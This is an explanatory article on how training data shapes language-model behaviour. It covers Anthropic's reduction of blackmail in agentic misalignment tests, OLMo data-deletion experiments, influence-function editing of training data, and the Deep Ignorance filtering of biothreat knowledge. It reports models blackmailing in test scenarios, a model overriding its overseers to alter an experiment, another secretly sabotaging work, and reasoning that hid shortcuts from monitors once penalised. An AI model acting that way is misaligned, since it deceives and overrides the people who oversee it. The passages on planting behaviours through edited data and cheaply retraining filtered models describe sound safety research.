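Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. The Next Web wrongly describes them as showing AI characters who face the same kind of trap and choose differently. Stories like that would have been another way of training on the test. The actual stories narrated the AI character's thoughts, and some showed it setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm, on the theory that a model's ideas about characters come largely from human psychology. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour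 by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

A much smaller set of chats did better than the documents, but the documents are still useful, partly because they are better at teaching the model what the constitution says. When the researchers turned the same documents into chats, with a question from a user and the information as the reply, the model learned the constitution's contents less well. The researchers suspect that a model trained to state unfamiliar facts in a chat may partly learn that the assistant makes things up.

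The model is trained on the documents before RL, so RL could have undone their effect. To check, the researchers prepared four versions of a small model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three were trained on the constitution documents and then on different chat data. The versions that did better before RL on harmlessness tasks still did better after it.

However, the models did not fully treat the documents as descriptions of themselves. They answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, as did Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. This difference is a milder form of the problem with names in the cancer research test.

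### Where "zero" comes from

*Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that the difficult advice data reduced agentic misalignment "to zero", but its results give a rate of about 1%. Its statement that rewriting the responses reduced the rate nineteenfold, from 19%, also relies on the 1% figure. Anthropic also added tool descriptions to some of its RL tasks, although the model never needed the tools. The paper describes a substantial reduction in misalignment from this change in its introduction, but only a "small but significant" gain in how fast the model improved in its results.

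Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on this test, with zero blackmail. But the company made many other changes to training over that period. From Opus 4.5 onward, it combined constitution documents, better chat data and more varied RL tasks. The perfect scores are evidence for that combination, and can't be credited to 3 million tokens of advice.

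### When training data resembles the test

A blackmail test is useful only if it indicates how a model would behave in situations nobody has tested. Training on close copies of the test can stop it from doing so, because the model gets better at the test while its behaviour elsewhere may hardly change.

Anthropic measured this with a broader automated assessment that none of the new data imitated. Training on scenarios like the honeypots didn't improve results on this assessment, even though it had sharply lowered the honeypot score. Training on difficult advice seemed equally good when judged by the honeypots alone, but the model trained that way did best on the broader assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

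Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the lookalike scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the controlled experiment.

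Haiku 4.5 is the first model on Anthropic's list of perfect scores, but Anthropic left the full results for an expanded version of the blackmail tests out of the model's system card, which Willison quotes. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

Later models have a different problem, because the test is now famous and their pretraining data may well describe it. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this wasn't possible for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

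To check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. It did this by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more. Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had replaced the lookalike scenarios with chats about users' ethical problems, hardly changed. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a post from the day of the model's release, tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave.

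That's encouraging, but the steering did not completely stop Opus 4.5 from mentioning tests. A commenter on the post pointed out that a larger model may be better at recognising a test without mentioning it. The post's author could not tell whether Anthropic had made any training changes besides dropping the lookalikes to reduce awareness of tests.

Anthropic's lookalike data improved a test score without improving behaviour in general, and Google accidentally caused a similar problem with a different kind of measurement. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google applied a penalty to the reasoning that a model writes before answering, according to a passage of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model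 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident at Anthropic, in which a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such errors matter for the blackmail tests because testers read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. But one of the post's contributors doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models.

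### Whether the behaviour is gone

Recent Claude models don't blackmail anyone in these scenarios, and they also do better on broader tests that Anthropic did not train on. This evidence is too narrow to support Anthropic's claim, reported by The Next Web, that it has eliminated blackmail from its production models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Opus 4.5's score of 0% applies to the current tests and doesn't guarantee how the model will behave in other situations. Anthropic also accepts that its audits can't rule out cases in which a model would choose to take catastrophic action.

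Tests with new scenarios have found new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research agent at an AI company. The agent has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled the objection. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and told the team what it had done each time. No Claude model in the study sabotaged the work secretly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs.

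The researchers were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Opus 4.5, so the 8 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice. The result does show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail tests may still override the people it works for when it has an ethical objection. Training a model to reason about ethics might encourage that, though nobody has tested this. The advice data may discourage it, since in the power-grid example Claude leaves the decision to the people responsible.

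### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic has published far more about this correction than OpenAI did about its goblin filter. Outsiders can read the instructions that generated much of the data, the size and effect of most datasets, and a complete example of the advice chats. The code for the original blackmail study is on GitHub. Another developer could follow the method with its own model and written principles, although Kutasov and colleagues caution that undocumented details may matter.

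Outsiders know that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test because the company disclosed it in the system card for Opus 4.5. The honeypot tests alone would not have revealed it. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, training on 85 million tokens of lookalike scenarios and training on 3 million tokens of advice each produced a misalignment rate of about 1%, so someone who ran only those tests could not have told the two models apart.

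## OLMo: deleting the examples that seem responsible

OpenAI published no test of its goblin filter, and Anthropic reduced blackmail mainly by adding data. Rosser and Lee tested deletion directly in a July 2026 post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They deleted the training examples that seemed responsible for seven habits of an OLMo 3 model, retrained it and measured the habits. For most of the habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests.

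### The experiment

Repeating OLMo's real fine-tuning dozens of times would have cost too much, so Rosser and Lee used a smaller version. They started from the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the public set with the same mix of subjects. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights attached to each layer, and left the model's own weights unchanged.

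They chose seven habits that distinguish the fine-tuned model from the model before fine-tuning: using heavy formatting such as bold text, arguing both sides, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. They wrote 100 questions for each habit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

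Rosser and Lee then used several attribution methods to score every example for each habit. They deleted the top-scoring 10% (25% in a second round), trained a new adapter on the rest, and asked the questions again. For comparison, they deleted the same number of examples at random. Training on less data makes a model a weaker assistant whichever examples are missing, so a habit can fade even if the deleted examples did not cause it.

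### Four ways to assign blame

The simplest method is to have another model score the examples. Gemini 3 Flash rated each one from -5 to 5 for how much it might encourage the habit. Rosser and Lee told the model to ignore the subject and look for indirect signs, such as going along with a user's mistaken assumption or avoiding disagreement. Those signs are clearly relevant to the habit of arguing both sides but have almost nothing to do with using bold text.

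A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads. A larger OLMo model wrote some answers that showed the habit strongly and others that showed the opposite. Rosser and Lee fitted a simple classifier to tell apart the activations on the two sets of answers, which gave a direction, $\hat{w}$. Each training example $x$ gets the score $\hat{w}^{\top}(h(x)-\mu)$, where $h(x)$ is the average activation on $x$ and $\mu$ is the average over all the examples. The score measures how far the example lies from that average along $\hat{w}$.

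The activation-shift method compares the model's activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee averaged this difference over questions that bring out the habit, then measured it for each training example. They gave high scores to examples whose difference pointed in the same direction as the average.

An influence function estimates what an example did without retraining the model. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Suppose that training gave one example, $z$, slightly more weight than the others. The network's weights, $\theta$, would settle in a slightly different place, and the habit would become slightly stronger or weaker. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the rate of change as

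$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The loss $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts the example, and its gradient, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which the example pulls the weights. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves. Where the loss curves only slightly, a small pull moves the weights a long way, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this. $f$ is a number that measures the habit, such as the average log-probability the model gives to answers that show it, and its gradient converts the movement of the weights into a change in the habit. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the habit.

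The formula takes the slope at the current solution and extends it in a straight line. Suppose a model consists of a single number, fitted by least squares to the data points 1, 2 and 6. The fitted number is their average, 3. The formula predicts that deleting the 6 would lower it to 2, but the correct result is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The approximation is accurate for tiny changes, such as deleting one example in 25,000, but not necessarily for larger ones, such as deleting 2,500 of them.

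Neural networks add further errors. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rarely happens. The number of entries in the Hessian is also the square of the number of weights, so nobody can invert it for a large model. Rosser and Lee used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and breaks its part of the Hessian into smaller matrices. Even so, the calculation took about two hours on eight H200 processors.

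### A test with a known culprit

Rosser and Lee checked whether these methods could find a cause at all by testing them on a problem with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. A model fine-tuned on the mixture became emergently misaligned, giving harmful answers to 18.72% of general questions. Rosser and Lee then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

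| How they chose the 6,000 | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge's labels nearly matched the true ones, because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it. The influence function did little better than chance. It caught more of the bad advice than the activation shift did, but deleting the examples it flagged left a more misaligned model. Either it missed the worst examples, or part of the difference is variation between training runs.

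Influence functions did better on a harder version of the problem. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on career advice that was all bad, so a judge that only separates good advice from bad would not help. About 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained each version 12 times with different random settings, so the influence scores seem to identify which bad examples matter most.

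However, a drop from 45% to 40% is a small improvement. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice misaligned the model about as much as training on all of it, so a filter that misses a few hundred examples may achieve very little. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that deleting 80% of the corrupted images left the fault in place.

Part of the weakness may come from how researchers describe the behaviour they want to explain. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sample answers in the calculation with a direction inside the model that represents the behaviour. Simple approximations of this method matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster.

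### What survived deletion

On OLMo's real fine-tuning data, the methods that had caught the bad financial advice mostly failed.

| Habit | Did deleting the top 10% beat random deletion? | After fine-tuning on coding or reasoning problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and heavy formatting | No | Returned, but weaker |
| Arguing both sides | No | Returned |
| Citing ethical frameworks | Only in a model that had barely become an assistant | Returned |
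| Leaning liberal | No | Returned |
| Favouring the Chinese government | No | Returned |
| Validating feelings | No | Returned, but weaker |
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes | Did not increase |

Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 examples at a time, but the model used the phrase "your feelings are valid" as often as before. The phrase should have been easy to remove, because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee don't report how many of those 50 were among the 2,500. Deleting exactly those 50 with a word search would have been a useful extra test.

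Bold text allowed a cleaner experiment, because a search can find every instance. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks that mark bold text and left the rest of each example unchanged. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall.

A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still leaned liberal and argued both sides. This is perhaps the strangest result, because few coding problems call for a political opinion.

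As people usually expect, deleting the examples that the judge or the probe had picked out reduced refusal, and adding the top quarter of them to the coding data brought it back. The apparent success with ethical frameworks was misleading, because that model scored like the one before fine-tuning on all the other habits too. For arguing both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted the judge's choices in steps, and the habit declined no faster than when they deleted examples at random.

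### A spread-out signal, or an existing character

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Each example may contribute a little to the habit, so that no small group is responsible for it. The dry economics answers in the study by Graham and colleagues shifted a model's political views in roughly this way. Alternatively, the model may already have learned to play an assistant with the usual mannerisms, and fine-tuning on almost any chat data makes it play that character more consistently.

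There is good evidence that the model already had a character before fine-tuning. OLMo's midtraining data includes instructions, reasoning and Tulu 3, an older fine-tuning collection that the developers partly reused in the fine-tuning set. The model had therefore probably seen examples much like the deleted ones, in data that was not filtered. Starting the unfine-tuned model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to move most of the habits towards their fine-tuned levels. Refusal did not increase, and a sizeable gap remained for bold text and validating feelings. Those were also the three habits that came back weakly or not at all after training on coding alone.

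Rosser and Lee then repeated the deletions for two habits on the model from before midtraining. Deletion worked modestly better there, especially for validating feelings. One would expect an improvement if midtraining had built the character, but the models that showed less of a habit were often also worse assistants.

But the character explanation does not cover everything. Rosser and Lee cut off answers from the fully fine-tuned model just before a habit appeared and asked models to continue them. By this test, fine-tuning had really taught both refusal and validating feelings, yet deleting examples worked only for refusal. The experiment doesn't settle why, but a model may pick up a comforting manner from many kinds of helpful answer and learn to refuse mostly from refusals.

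The experiment's small scale may also have biased the result. The imitation gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3 model. A short run on 1% of the data with a small adapter has little chance to teach the model anything new, so it may mostly bring out what the model already knew. A full run might teach the model more, which would give a filter more to prevent.

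If habits come from earlier stages, a developer has to look for them there. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported informally that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from RL. The Deep Ignorance experiment tested a different and much larger operation, filtering a whole subject out of pretraining.

### The wrong examples, or the wrong operation

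Deletion may fail partly because the useful examples aren't the ones a person would expect. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to check whether influence functions found those sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a keyword search found them perfectly.

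Many of the apparent mistakes were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For a fact linking two names, the high-scoring sentences usually mentioned only one of them. A developer who deleted every sentence stating the fact would leave this indirect support in place.

Luo and colleagues suspected that the problem was deleting the examples rather than how they were chosen. They studied the habit of admitting that a question has no known answer in four small open models, and used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples, or counting them twice, had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions and replacing the answers worked much better. Answers that admitted ignorance strengthened the habit and confident answers weakened it, and both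 had larger effects than the same replacements in random examples.

They repeated the test with refusal on OLMo 2 7B, which started with a safety score of 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal only lowered the score to 0.825. Rewriting the answers in those examples to comply lowered it to 0.416, and doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631, so much of the effect came from the new answers and some from the choice of examples.

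This makes sense, because deleting a refusal leaves all the other examples of the same behavior, while rewriting it adds an example of the opposite behavior. But rewriting examples to strengthen refusal also halved the model's score on harmless questions that sound dangerous. And rewriting doesn't always work, since removing the asterisks from Rosser and Lee's bold text was a kind of rewriting and had no effect.

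### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, is more optimistic about finding faults in training data. It also has a commercial interest, and its *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) presents the research alongside an invitation to sign up for Silico, its platform for designing models. But the work is unusually easy to check because it uses OLMo's public preference data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) notes that the researchers also needed its intermediate checkpoints and training recipes.

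Deletion worked most clearly in an earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). After preference tuning, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on its old refusals from those on its new compliant answers. For each training pair, they also subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, and looked for pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction. In many of the pairs they found, the preferred answer was the compliant one.

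Deleting 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out those from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84%. Once the researchers had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge.

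As in Rosser and Lee, the affected behaviour is refusal. The main difference is which method worked best. The judge beat the other methods in the test with financial advice, where the fault was visible in the text. Goodfire's judge scored the toxicity of each answer, which is only part of what makes a pair teach a model to comply.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the full paper behind *Predictive Data Debugging*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to identify such faults before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They group related features and count how often each group is active in the preferred and rejected answers. A concept that appears mainly in preferred answers should become more common after training.

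For Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci (OLMo 3's set of about 260,000 preference pairs), these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group changed. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, accounting for 58%. The researchers tested the predictions on prompts from Dolci, so the figures don't measure how well the method predicts answers to other questions.

The search found faults that few people would think to test for. Dolci rewarded compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction, praise for nonsensical physics theories, and a small set of stories in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

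Removing such lessons was harder than finding them. Besides filtering, Bhalla and colleagues tried reward shaping, which replaces the training reward $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. A larger $\lambda$ can push the model further than the data alone would, which is an important advantage over deletion, since deletion can only stop the data from teaching something.

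They also added mentions of goblins to 5% of the training examples, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers on one set of tests. Filtering out the relevant tokens and reward shaping both greatly reduced these mentions. This was an easy case, like the financial advice, because the planted examples were the only source of the habit and could be identified by the word "goblin".

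Habits that came from elsewhere were harder to remove. The researchers filtered the objectionable fan fiction out of Dolci, but the model still became more willing to write it. They then found a larger collection of similar stories in OLMo's supervised fine-tuning data. Flattery in general was already common before preference tuning, and penalising it more heavily did not reduce it below that level. Of four faults tied to particular kinds of prompt, only inventing web links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and that fix was partial.

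Bhalla and colleagues reduced bold text by filtering individual tokens during preference tuning, while Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks during supervised fine-tuning and saw no change. These results don't contradict each other, because Bhalla and colleagues defined full success as a return to the amount of bold the model had used just before preference tuning. They prevented an increase, which is easier than removing bold text the model already produces. They also found that filtering one kind of formatting often reduced the others, as one would expect if the model learns a general style.

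### Editing documents instead of deleting them

Influence functions can also help someone put a behaviour into a model. In *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the researchers chose influential training documents and calculated small edits that should produce a behaviour they wanted. The UK AI Security Institute helped to fund and write the study. J Rosser led both this study and the OLMo experiment.

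The method extends the earlier formula from changing an example's weight to changing its contents. If an edit $\delta$ turns document $z$ into $z+\delta$ in a training set of $n$ documents, the weights should move by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left[\nabla_z \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\right]\delta$$

The bracket describes how editing the document changes its effect on the weights. The researchers limited the size of the edit and searched for the one that would move the weights furthest towards the behaviour.

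This worked reliably with small image classifiers. The researchers altered 100 of 45,000 training pictures, by amounts too small to see, to push the classifier toward a chosen label, such as "ship" for a particular picture of a car. They paired 200 test pictures with each of ten possible labels, and the probability of the chosen label rose in all 2,000 trials. The chosen label was the classifier's top answer in 10% of trials before the change and 37% after.

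The effect was much weaker in a small language model trained on children's stories. Rosser and colleagues changed about a tenth of the tokens in each of 100 stories to make the model write, for example, "cat" instead of "bee". The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the model's top choice changed at only about 0.1% of the places tested. In the image tests, the effect faded with longer retraining. They see no good evidence that such edits would survive full pretraining or post-training.

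*Infusion* is compatible with the failed deletions in OLMo because its standard for success is lower. It can count a small rise in the probability of a word as success, while Rosser and Lee wanted a habit to disappear from complete answers. In both studies, it was difficult to move a model away from something it had learned well. In *Infusion*'s tests with a simple cipher, the edits mostly strengthened tendencies the model already had and could not change its answer when it was confident and correct.

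The disagreement over bold text is unresolved because the experiments differ in the model, the training stage and the amount of data, as well as in the filter. Someone could settle it by applying the same filter at each stage of OLMo's training, including midtraining, and measuring the model's use of bold text after each stage. The data and checkpoints are public, so the main obstacle is the cost of retraining.

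## The Deep Ignorance experiment: leaving out dangerous knowledge or suppressing it later

Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that their model had probably picked up before they began deleting. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text related to biological weapons out of a corpus before training language models from scratch on the rest. They compared these models with others that were trained on the full corpus and then had the knowledge suppressed. The filtered models scored little better than chance on questions about the subject, and they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the suppressed ones. But they answered well when the prompt contained the information.

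The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen questions and answers, but someone who has the weights can skip the screening and train the model to stop refusing. An attacker can recover less if the model never learned the dangerous facts.

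Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3's larger model. The researchers measured "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless itself but closely related to dangerous knowledge.

### A word list and a classifier

The filter had two stages. The first was a simple text search for key terms that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's post on the study, also called *Deep Ignorance*. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, and these made up more than 90% of the corpus. The second stage used a small classifier to assess what each remaining document was about. Filtering more than 400 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 processors and less than 1% of the computation used to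 train a model.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it deleted only 4.96%. So the classifier cleared almost half of the midtraining documents that the word list had flagged. If it was right about them, the strong filter deleted nearly as much harmless science as relevant text from the midtraining data. OpenAI had the same problem with the word "frog", but missing a frog is harmless. Missing dangerous text is not, and O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much.

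The deletions did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained every model on the same number of tokens, which meant repeating a little of the text that was left after filtering. With the weak filter, they also replaced deleted documents with scientific ones that the classifier had cleared. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't show.

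### Testing for ignorance

It is hard to show that a model doesn't know something. The main test, WMDP-Bio, is a public set of questions with four options each, so random guessing should score 25%. But a model that knows no biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest option. That is close to the score of the unfiltered model, which the team trained only until it passed 50%.

The researchers therefore made two harder versions. In the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. In the second, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer on its own. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the second version. With the options visible, suppression lowered scores slightly more than filtering did, perhaps because a filtered model can still use clues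 in the wording.

### Filtering against suppression

The main rival to filtering was circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that the team chose because it had done best in earlier comparisons. It trains small adapters that change a model's activations. If $h(x)$ stands for the original activations on a text $x$ and $h'(x)$ for the new ones, the training aims for

$$h'(x) \approx h(x) \text{ on harmless text}, \qquad h'(x)\cdot h(x) \approx 0 \text{ on harmful text}$$

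The second condition puts the new activations at right angles to the old ones, so later layers can no longer use the information in them. The researchers also tried a variant that disturbs the activations during training to bring the knowledge back, and trains the model to resist this. The two methods did about equally well.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the options visible | Knowledge reduced | Reduced slightly more |
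| Questions with the options hidden | About chance | Slightly above the filtered models |
| Prompt with 16 solved examples | Some protection | Better protection |
| Retraining on unrelated text | No change | Failed quickly |
| Retraining on relevant biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | No protection | Protected |
| Retraining, with the answer also supplied | Failed | Failed |

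The two methods work about equally well until someone changes the model's weights. In the longest test of retraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 305 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one, according to a summary in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a page of forum posts by one of the study's two lead authors. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text in the original training, so an attacker could feasibly train for longer.

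### Why absence lasts longer

Fine-tuning the models on unrelated text, in this case Wikipedia articles, gave the best evidence of what the two methods do. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the model could answer biology questions again. The filtered models were fine-tuned on the same articles and their scores didn't change, so the articles can't have taught the answers. Circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the model.

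That makes sense, given how circuit breaking works. The adapters scramble the activations but leave the original weights unchanged, so further training only has to disturb the scrambling to recover the knowledge. A filtered model has no suppressed knowledge to recover, so it has to learn each fact from text that contains it or indirectly supports it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the same comparison between filtering and unlearning, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Its unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, the one trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many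 tokens as the unlearned model to reach that point, and the one trained with the strictest filter needed 13 times as many.

An advantage of 1.5 times is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different subjects, models and unlearning methods, so they don't contradict each other, but filtering does not always beat unlearning by a factor of ten.

Besides filtering out dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the midtraining data. This didn't make filtering more effective, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at picking up clues in the tests.

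### Deleting words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents removes harmless text along with the text it targets. An article on hydroponic farming may have one sentence on foodborne germs and otherwise be about water use, and a document filter can remove that sentence only by removing the whole article.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They multiplied the contribution of each token, $x_t$, to the training objective by a switch, $m_t$, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

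$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token. The medical words remain in the model's input as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. The strictest version also replaces those words with a blank marker, so they never appear in the input.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to a model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents. It also removed medical knowledge far more thoroughly. On medical text, the largest model trained with the strictest token filter did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

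Someone still has to decide which tokens are medical, and "virus" might come from an article on computer security. So the researchers trained a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a word. It made mistakes, but they found a poor classifier could still work if they set it to delete more, which also removes some harmless text.

### Answers in the prompt

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking protected better because it scrambles activations about the subject whether the information comes from the training data or the prompt. Combining the two methods gave the widest protection, but it failed when the researchers retrained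 the model and also supplied the abstract.

In 2025 they thought this weakness mattered less than it might seem, because anyone with a search tool that finds dangerous information could read it without the model's help. O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument, which he made when most people used models as chatbots. He points out that he knows how to code and still gets much more done with AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An agent may likewise help someone use dangerous information they already have.

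He also worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering", and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution for open models. One reader replied that they had seen little sign of companies doing so.

### The price of putting it back

The most direct challenge to the 2025 result came in October 2026, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to run the original experiment. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one run of the retraining attack takes about 10 hours on a single H200 processor and costs about 50 dollars. They conclude that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than 100 dollars. O'Brien's summary suggests that the original runs did not fully reverse it, but a few thousand more training steps would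 add little to the cost.

O'Brien and colleagues had expected data to be the bigger obstacle. Building the WMDP question sets and accompanying documents had cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues accept that an attacker may lack a suitable dataset or the skill to use one, so the low price applies only to an attacker who has both.

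Filtering is already the usual safeguard for open biological models. Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, but anyone can download and modify the model. Their own experiment was on protein language models, which learn to predict hidden parts of a protein from the rest.

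Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As with medicine, the effect was larger in larger models. Most of it came from a single family of viruses that the unfiltered models had learned especially well, so the protection for other families is weaker than the average.

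Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in every case and cost 47 to 79 dollars for the largest model. The missing sequences come from a public database, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on hardly exists here.

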